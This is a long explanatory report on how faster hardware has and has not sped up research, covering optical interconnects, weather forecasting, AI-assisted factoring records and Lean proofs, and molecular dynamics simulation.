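Commercial systems already use light to move data between electronic processors. At 10 gigahertz, an electrical signal fades about 10,000 times as fast per metre as an optical one, according to McMahon. Light hasn't replaced wires everywhere because the optical equipment at each end takes up space and uses energy. A typical 400-gigabit optical transceiver uses around 10 watts, or 25 picojoules per bit, compared with 1 to 10 picojoules for sending a bit electrically to another chip. Fibre is therefore more efficient than wire only over long distances.

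Manufacturers are now moving the conversion closer to the processor to shorten the electrical part of the route. According to Oaks-Leaf, NVIDIA has begun to integrate optics with its chips for this purpose. Both companies behind the 2025 processors also make links. Lightelligence says it has launched an optical network that joins many graphics processors into one system. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company showed four racks of production hardware in 2025. The hardware included a link that sends 16 colours through the same connection and, by the company's own figures, has eight times the bandwidth density of existing products. Lightmatter began its account of the photonic processor by saying that connecting millions of chips was the more urgent problem.

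Better links mainly increase the throughput of large machines. At 1 terabyte per second, sending a gigabyte from one chip to another takes about a millisecond. A link with eight times the bandwidth would reduce that to about an eighth of a millisecond, and training a large AI model involves many such transfers. Faster links also make it practical to divide a language model's weights among more chips, which can raise the number of tokens per second for each user.

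Short messages benefit much less, because light takes about 150 nanoseconds to travel through 30 metres of fibre, whatever the bandwidth. A 10-kilobyte message would take 160 nanoseconds on the first link and about 151 on the faster one, so a calculation that waits for a long series of short replies would run only 6% faster.

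## Weather forecasting: what more computing power has bought

Faster hardware speeds up research only if researchers can turn it into results, and weather forecasting has the longest record of how well they do this. A group in Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, for weather that had already happened, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954. Forecasters can compare every forecast with the weather that followed, so they can measure how much they have improved.

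### How a model steps the atmosphere forward

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and stores the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each. It uses the laws of fluid motion and heat to calculate how fast these values change, based on conditions in the cell and its neighbours. If a cell is cooling by 0.6 degrees an hour, a ten-minute time step lowers its temperature by 0.1 degrees. The model updates every cell in this way, recalculates the rates and takes the next step.

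Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than a cell, so the model estimates their average effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, describe the main model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran at the time. It had two million columns of cells, each cell 16 km wide, and calculated a ten-day forecast in 1,440 steps, each covering ten minutes of weather.

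Halving the horizontal grid spacing gives four times as many columns. The time step usually has to halve too, because the calculation can become unstable if air or a pressure wave crosses more than about one cell per step. The total computation therefore rises 8-fold, or 16-fold if the vertical spacing also halves. *Numerical Prediction of High-Impact Local Weather* (Xue, Droegemeier and Weber, 2008) considers 8-fold a good estimate in practice. Vertical spacing is already fine and often determines the time step, so the step may not need to halve, but finer grids tend to need more complex parameterisations. If each halving takes 8 times as much computation, going from 12 km to 1 km takes 12³, or 1,728, times as much.

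ECMWF's grid spacing shrank from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By the same rule, this takes about 12,700 times as much computing. Bauer and colleagues put the growth in computing power at tenfold every five years, which compounds to about 25-million-fold over that period. This leaves a factor of about 2,000 for other uses, such as more vertical levels, better parameterisations and ensembles. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, often 50, from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

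Weather models suit parallel computers because the cells can be divided among many processors, but the time steps have to run in order. Bauer and colleagues expect models with 1 km cells to use steps of a few seconds. Even with ten-second steps, a ten-day forecast would need 86,400 steps, and finishing it in an hour would leave about 0.04 seconds for each. Neighbouring processors also have to exchange data at every step, so latency adds to the time each step takes, and Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding processors.

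Even before clock frequencies stopped rising, a higher frequency would have done little to speed up these programs, because memory supplied data too slowly. Xue and colleagues calculated that a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 would need 182 gigabytes of data per second to run at full speed if it never reused any, but its memory could supply only 6.4. Their own weather model typically ran at 5 to 15% of an ordinary processor's peak speed.

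### Computing power and forecast errors

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much computing had contributed. They used records from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, on the capacity of its computers since the 1950s and the errors in its temperature forecasts. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. For three-day forecasts, their best fit is

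error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(C)

where C is computing power in billions of operations per second. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore goes with a fall of a third of a degree.

NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year on a fitted trend, which makes it roughly 130 million times as great in 2017 as in 1972. The formula linking computing power to temperature forecast error gives a fall of 2.7 °F for this increase, nearly all of the actual 2.8 °F. Reducing the error by another full degree would take about a thousand times as much computing power. This is less surprising given that a thousandfold increase makes a model's horizontal grid spacing only ten times smaller.

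The straight line can't continue forever, because it eventually predicts negative errors. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, which matches the data almost as well. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the three-day error by about 8%. Under either formula, steady improvement needs exponential growth in computing power.

Showing that computing caused the improvement is much harder. In the regression, computing explains 73 to 94% of the variation in forecast errors, but satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same decades, and that share can include their contributions. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues compared changes from one data point to the next instead of overall trends.

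| Forecast range | Fall in error per tenfold increase in computing | Variation explained by overall trends | Variation explained by changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.33 °F | 94% | 37% |
| 4 days | 0.35 °F | 90% | 4% |
| 5 days | 0.33 °F | 92% | 8% |
| 6 days | 0.36 °F | 76% | 0.4% |
| 7 days | 0.30 °F | 73% | 3% |

Only the three-day result remains statistically significant. The test is hard to pass, because forecasters may need years to make full use of a new computer and there are only about 20 data points. Thompson and colleagues rely more on NOAA's own experiments. Before buying a machine, the agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. These experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't show that it produced 94% of the historical gain.

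### Days gained per decade

Forecasters often measure progress by how far ahead they can predict with a given accuracy. Bauer and colleagues put the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), one-week forecasts had become about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980. Computing power grew tenfold every five years, so each extra day came with about 100 times as much computing.

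Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to separate the causes of improvement in ECMWF's forecasts. They used a simple model of how errors grow and past forecasts from a fixed version of the system, whose forecasts could improve only through additional observations. Improvements to the forecast model contributed most, through both finer grids and better physics. Better starting conditions made a large contribution around 2000, and additional observations contributed less. All the forecasts came from the satellite era, so the study doesn't measure how much the arrival of satellites improved forecasting.

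These results rank the contributions without giving percentages, and computing is not a separate category. It made possible both the finer grid and much of the improvement in starting conditions. In 1997, ECMWF introduced 4D-Var, a method that searches for the starting state that best fits the observations over several hours. By 2015 this took around 100 iterations for each 12-hour period. The method made satellite data much more useful, and after 1999, forecasts for the southern hemisphere became almost as good as those for the northern. That gain required the satellites, more than ten years of work on the method, and computers fast enough to run it. Bauer and colleagues also consider the contributions hard to separate, because each one makes the others more valuable.

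Some forecast errors come from missing measurements, which a faster computer can't supply. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. ECMWF reran the forecast, this time keeping the simulated weather over the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations are scarce, close to its later best estimate of the actual weather there. This removed about half the error over Europe.

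A finer grid can also introduce errors. Polichtchouk (2026), in *Horizontal and vertical resolution, hydrostatic and non-hydrostatic dynamics*, explains that ECMWF's model makes the stratosphere too cold when its horizontal grid is fine but its vertical levels are too far apart. Adding levels solves this but takes considerable computing power. More accurate interpolation between the existing levels also helps and needs less.

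### Chaos

Even a perfect model would have to start from imperfect measurements, and small errors grow. If these errors doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately would extend the forecast by 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement would add another 6.6 days, so there would be no fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts could reach.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the atmosphere grow faster at smaller scales, which limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from the second-largest weather systems to the largest, two days for the step before that, one day for the step before that, and so on. However small the scale at which it starts, the error reaches the largest systems within 4 + 2 + 1 + ... = 8 days. This limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Better computers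 and instruments can confine the initial error to smaller scales, but each step down adds less time to the forecast than the last.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report based on an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates were somewhat higher. A 2019 study estimated that cutting current errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. The limit also depends on the size of the weather system. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events and about a month for the largest patterns.

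### Models that learn from past weather

A learned weather model uses a neural network instead of solving the equations of fluid motion. Its developers train the network on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours after a given moment. The training data comes from a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a physical model to reconstruct past weather across the whole grid. For a longer forecast, the network takes its own prediction as the next input.

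*GraphCast* (2022) describes a learned model that makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. The model outperformed the best single-run physical forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. It advances six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps instead of the 1,440 needed with ten-minute steps.

This success was unexpected because one earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that it is possible because the training data leaves out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network can learn their average effect on larger weather systems without reproducing the rapid growth of small-scale errors.

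They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made errors about seven times smaller than one given everything. They also ran the published versions of Pangu-Weather, another learned model. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. Part of that difference may arise simply because the one-hour version's errors are fed back into it 24 times as often.

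Learned models might also change estimates of the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of past GraphCast forecasts to bring them closer to the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by 86%. In a smaller set with longer optimisation, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. But the procedure requires knowing the later weather, so it can't yet produce a real forecast. The adjusted starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found no butterfly effect in the usual learned models, so long forecasts from them are weak evidence about the real atmosphere's limit.

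### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

Forecasters used to need two kinds of model for hurricanes. Coarse global models were better at predicting a storm's track, which depends on large air currents, while fine local models were better at predicting its strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single learned model that predicts both. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms.

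One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a TPU, Google's AI chip, so 1,000 forecasts would take at most 17 hours on one chip, or ten minutes on a hundred. The model creates different scenarios by slightly varying the network itself, a method introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025).

The results appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 to 2025, the model provided at least a day more lead time on average than leading operational models, according to the abstract in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. Its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier two-day ones, an improvement that had previously taken about a decade.

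DeepMind's hurricane model has also done well in real time. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reviewed the 2026 season up to 6 September in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). He found that DeepMind's track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days. On storm strength, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

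DeepMind's forecasts can jump around from one run to the next, as they did for Hurricane Lowell in September. Human forecasters change theirs more gradually because people have to plan evacuations around them. Other learned models have had more trouble with storm strength. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports a persistent tendency to underestimate it. A correction by ECMWF cut this error in its learned model to a third in tests on 2025 storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that recent learned models can beat physical ones on a storm's location but still have biases in its strength.

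### Faster chips, data and method

Previously, extending the forecast range by a day took a decade and about 100 times as much computing. Google DeepMind's model gained a day while using far less computing per forecast than a physical model. Its grid cells are 28 km wide, which the company says is 100 times coarser than in traditional models. A version with 111 km cells also performs well. The company says researchers don't yet fully understand why such coarse grids are enough.

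The gain therefore didn't come from using more computing power on each forecast. The Pangu-Weather comparison supports this, since changing the time step made a difference of more than seven days with the same training records. Fast AI chips still mattered because they make it practical to train large networks and run 1,000 scenarios, but the accuracy probably came mainly from the data and the method.

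The training data depended heavily on earlier computers. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that physics-based models had built the baseline for training the AI models. Decades of work on physical models and satellites went into the reanalyses, and ECMWF still uses a physical model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Faster chips alone could not have produced DeepMind's forecasts in 1990, because most of the records didn't exist yet.

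ECMWF has planned to refine its physical model's grid from 9 km to 4.4 km, which would take about 8.6 times as much computing by the usual rule. Polichtchouk noted in April 2026 that machine learning had made this plan uncertain. Physical models may still be needed to forecast extremes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which machine-learning models failed to predict events more extreme than any in their training data. Getting more examples of such events would be slow, because weather records accumulate only in real time.

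## Mathematics: which problems fall to more computation

Faster computing should help mathematics more directly than any other field, because mathematicians don't need measurements, laboratories or test chips. How much it helps depends first on how quickly the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem.

### Search and problem size

Suppose a lock has n switches and opens for only one combination of on and off. There are 2ⁿ combinations. A machine that tries a billion per second needs 13 days to go through every combination of 50 switches, and 26 days for 51. Doubling the machine's speed therefore lets it handle one more switch in the same time.

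Supercomputer throughput rose 2,100-fold from 2008 to 2026. The table shows how much larger a problem this increase lets a supercomputer solve in the same time, assuming the program can use the whole machine.

| Problem | Growth of the work | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | n³ | 1,000 | 12,800 |
| Factoring a number | Sieve formula below | 896 bits | about 1,200 bits |
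| Trying every combination of n switches | 2ⁿ | 50 | 61 |

A computer search can disprove a statement about all numbers by finding one counterexample, but it cannot prove the statement by checking a finite number of cases. Before 2026, computers had confirmed trillions of cases of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but infinitely many remained unchecked.

### Factoring with the number field sieve

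Factoring a number N means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA encryption relies on this being hard when N is the product of two large primes. The fastest known method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve, which takes roughly this many steps:

L(N) = exp((64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

For an 829-bit number, ln N is about 575 and ln ln N about 6.35, so the exponent is 1.923 × 8.31 × 3.43 = 54.8. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

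| Bits | Exponent | Work (829 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 54.8 | 1 |
| 862 | 55.8 | 2.6 |
| 896 | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| 1,024 | 60.1 | 200 |
| 2,048 | 81.0 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |

Factoring an 896-bit number takes 6.7 times the work of factoring an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes 30 times the work of an 896-bit one. Around these sizes, each doubling of computing power adds about 25 bits, or seven to eight decimal digits, to the numbers that can be factored. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum for RSA today, needs 35 billion times the work of an 896-bit one. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take about 70 years to grow that much.

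The formula leaves out smaller terms and memory limits, but it fits recent records fairly well. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks these records, factoring a 795-bit number took about 900 core-years in 2019, and factoring an 829-bit number took about 2,700. That is a threefold increase, while the formula gives a 2.7-fold increase.

The sieve looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. If N = 1,649, dividing 41² by N leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, N must divide 114² − 80², which is (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives the factorization 1,649 = 17 × 97.

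For large N, the computer has to collect an enormous number of remainders that factor into small primes, as 32 and 200 do. Machines can do this sieving separately, but they have to exchange data constantly during the next step, which is solving a huge system of equations to find a set of remainders whose product is a square. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that sieving for the 829-bit number took 2,450 core-years and solving the equations took 250. Unlimited computing power for the sieving alone would therefore have cut the total by a factor of at most 11.

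A better algorithm can speed up a calculation more than a faster computer can. To factor an 896-bit number N, the quadratic sieve, the leading method of the 1980s, takes roughly exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)) steps, about 600 times as many as the number field sieve. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that in November a Google AI system proved that factoring is possible in the number field sieve's class of running times. The number field sieve's running time rests on unproven assumptions, and the best previously proven running time, from 1992, was in the slower class of the quadratic sieve. The new algorithm is a theoretical advance and doesn't threaten encryption in practice.

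### The RSA records of September 2026

The 829-bit record of 2020 took tens of thousands of machines a few months. It stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, another AI company, factored an 896-bit number with the company's language model Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*).

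AI coding agents, which write and run programs largely on their own, helped with both records. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explains that the agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, adds that Claude ran the 896-bit calculation as a low-priority job on up to 2,048 GPUs, in the gaps between Anthropic's regular work. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of about 1,100 GPUs at a time.

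By the sieve formula, the 896-bit number would have taken about 18,000 core-years on the processors used for the 2020 record, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of those cores. For the 862-bit number, which took 13.5 GPU-years, each GPU did the work of about 500. This is a large gain from hardware, but GPUs had been available for years, and the leading factoring program didn't use them until the agents rewrote it. Weis said the sieve itself hadn't become meaningfully faster.

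Timing the same software on different chips gives a better idea of what newer hardware contributes. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* lists the time one program takes to factor a 100-digit number on different GPUs. NVIDIA's TITAN RTX, from 2018, takes 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the H100, from 2022, takes 51 seconds. The newer chip is 4.3 times as fast and has 3.7 times as many cores, so most of the gain came from parallelism. At the size of the current factoring records, a 4.3-fold gain in speed makes it possible to factor a number about 50 bits longer in the same time.

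Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of GPUs. The formula supports this, since it implies that breaking such a key would take about 900 GPU-years, or ten months on 1,100 GPUs, if the equation-solving step also scaled well.

### The four-colour theorem

Unlike factoring, most mathematical problems become searches only after someone has had the right idea. The best-known early example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, making it the first famous theorem to be proved with the help of a computer.

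There are infinitely many maps, so Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken couldn't check each one to prove that four colours are always enough. Instead, they supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of just under 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that an even smaller map would also need five colours, so the original map could not have been the smallest.

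The 1976 proof of the four color theorem took more than a thousand hours of computer time. A machine a thousand times as fast would have finished in an hour or two, but mathematicians had spent most of the 124 years since the problem was posed in 1852 finding a way to reduce it to a finite list of cases.

Many mathematicians disliked the proof of the four colour theorem because nobody could check all of it by hand and it didn't explain why four colours are enough. In 2005, Georges Gonthier answered the first complaint by writing out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, but the second complaint has returned in 2026.

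### Proofs in Lean

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs, and Lean is the one used for most of the results of 2026. A mathematician writes every definition and step as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones and a few basic axioms. Users share their definitions and theorems in a library called Mathlib.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for help checking a difficult proof of his that he wasn't entirely sure of. The mathematician who led the effort thought it could take a year or more (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Lean had confirmed the result by July 2021.

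In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had published the original proof in 1995, so the agents were translating a known argument and filling in its details. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The Lean proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

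The agents broke the theorem into smaller statements, broke those into smaller ones, and so on. A proof could use a statement below it before anyone had proved that statement, so agents could work on thousands of pieces at once, even though the steps depended on one another in a long chain. An agent could build on a statement that turned out to be false, so other agents usually checked each statement first, and they caught several errors.

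Parallel work also produced a lot of repetition. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. This looks like the crowding that λ represents in the speed-explosion equations, although copying a statement by machine uses far fewer resources than duplicating a laboratory experiment.

Checking the finished proof needs little computing. A clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 core-hours. The 829-bit factoring record used about 40,000 times as much.

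A human project at Imperial College London, funded from 2024 to 2029, aims in that period only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the late 1980s. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the project is also building a general library that people can read and reuse, while Anthropic's version proves many of its theorems only in the special cases needed for Fermat's.

In October, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the Lean version in 24 days. The agents exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

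### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI systems also began to solve open problems in large numbers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

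This was mainly a gain in throughput, since separate chips could work on each problem without waiting for the others. With twice as many chips, OpenAI could have tried 8,000 problems in the same time and, if they were equally hard, made progress on about 740.

More chips would probably have helped less with the 3,600 or so problems on which the model made no progress. The model can probably solve some problems almost every time and others almost never, and repeated attempts help little with the second group. If every attempt at every problem had instead had an independent 9.3% chance of success, ten attempts at each would have raised the number of problems on which the model succeeded from 372 to about 2,500.

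### The Riemann hypothesis

The year's most famous result concerned the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some simple exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

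In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result. *Scientific American* wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. In July, he had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another decades-old problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

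Few people had expected the Riemann proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Expert forecasters had put the chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of 2026 at 10%. (The prizes are $1 million each, for seven famous problems.)

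Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a paper, and volunteers checked it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's version. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

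### Hardware, models and agents

Faster chips can't explain much of the change between August and November. Epoch AI estimates that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, or about 9% in three months. The leading AI supercomputers have grown more quickly, by about 2.7-fold a year, but that is only 28% in three months. Anthropic may have devoted many more of its chips to the problem, or used a better model.

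Human guidance changed too. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Public accounts describe the proof's ideas in far more detail than the hardware behind it, so nobody outside Anthropic can divide the credit precisely.

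The large number of agents clearly mattered for the Fermat proof, because a single agent working at the same rate would have had to prove all 29,511 theorems in turn. Faster chips would also have helped, since the agents had little to wait for except their own output, each other and the compiler. An agent that generates text twice as fast can finish a proof in roughly half the time, the kind of gain that Yudkowsky's speed explosion requires. Most other fields have more delays that faster chips would not shorten.

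But checking can cause delays. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and wrote it out fully in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a rival approach with Alpöge, held back one of their results because its Lean verification hadn't finished.

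### Elliptic curves

More computation has been less decisive for elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A line through two points with fractional coordinates usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few points can generate infinitely many others. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to generate all the points of this kind. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

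Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record reached 29 only in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006 raised the record to at least 32 (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Raising the record by three ranks in a few months is fast progress for the field. But finding curves of high rank, even 32, can't establish whether ranks have a limit or where it would be. Settling the question will take a proof, and the Riemann result suggests that AI may eventually find one, though not simply by testing more curves.

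### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding and that solutions are only a proxy for it. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

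Two months later, the Riemann proof gave them a strong example. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but gave up after more than 250,000 pages and called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At 100 pages a day, reading it would take about seven years. Tao had said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. People will have to search the proof to find out whether it contains either.

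One reply is that computer-checked proofs remove a slow step from research. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Williams reported on 24 November that mathematicians were still working through the draft. Lean users certified Alpöge's much longer proof in a day. For some purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Hundreds of papers and books derive results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on a conjecture.

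This reply works for correctness, but people who want to build on a proof also need to know which of its ideas work elsewhere, and a checker can't identify those. The new proofs may be awkward to reuse even in other programs. When Anthropic moved its Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

Human attention is already scarce in mathematics. Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed contributions waiting in mid-2026, and it requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Faster computers would lengthen that queue unless they also helped people explain and review the results. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't award its $1 million prize for the Riemann proof until the published solution has withstood at least two years of public scrutiny, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean社区通过“形式化验证* (2026).

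## Proteins and drugs: fast computation, slow experiments

A computer can check a finished proof, but it can't establish that a drug is safe and effective, because people have to take the drug first. Drug research therefore combines a great deal of computation with experiments that last for years.

Much of the computation concerns proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Researchers can simulate a protein's atoms to see how it moves, or predict its shape with a neural network trained on laboratory measurements.

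### Molecular dynamics

A molecular dynamics program calculates the force on every atom in a protein and the surrounding water. It moves each atom slightly, according to Newton's laws, and then recalculates the forces. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only a few femtoseconds. Many proteins take around a millisecond to fold, according to C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (2012). Simulating a millisecond takes 500 billion steps of 2 femtoseconds each.

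Processors can divide up the atoms within a time step, but each step depends on the positions from the one before. Shaw, Dror and colleagues explain in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* that simulating more atoms gives a parallel computer more to do at once, while simulating a longer time does not. Researchers have looked for ways around this, such as the parallel-in-time method in *Path-accelerated molecular dynamics* (2019), but most simulations still run their steps in order.

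Adding more ordinary chips soon helps much less. In one test in the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide* (2025), two H100 chips simulated 16.0 nanoseconds of a molecular system per day, and four simulated only 21.1. At the faster rate, simulating a millisecond would take about 130 years.

### The Anton supercomputers

D. E. Shaw Research designed a series of supercomputers, called Anton, solely for molecular dynamics. The first began work in October 2008 and simulated more than 15 microseconds per day. One run covered 1,031 microseconds of a small protein called BPTI, while the longest comparable simulation before Anton had covered 10 microseconds. The first molecular dynamics simulation of a protein, in 1977, was also of BPTI and covered 8.8 picoseconds, according to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023). The Anton run, about three decades later,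 was more than 100 million times longer.

Anton's clock frequency was only 485 MHz, less than a sixth of Roadrunner's. It was fast because it had circuits that only calculated forces between pairs of atoms, and because its communication latency was low. *Overcoming Communication Latency Barriers in Massively Parallel Scientific Computation* (Dror, Grossman and colleagues, 2011) reports that sending a message took 162 nanoseconds between neighbouring Anton chips, compared with 2,160 between Roadrunner's nodes. Anton completed each 2-femtosecond simulation step in about 11.5 microseconds, enough time for only five Roadrunner messages in a row.

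The third version simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day, over 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer available at the time, according to *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021). Each step takes about 1.7 microseconds. From the first machine to the third, the number of steps per second rose about sevenfold while the number of atoms rose from tens of thousands to a million, so parallel work again grew faster than serial speed. Communication between chips has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so the company designed a new network for the machine, described in *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (Shim, Greskamp and colleagues, 2022).

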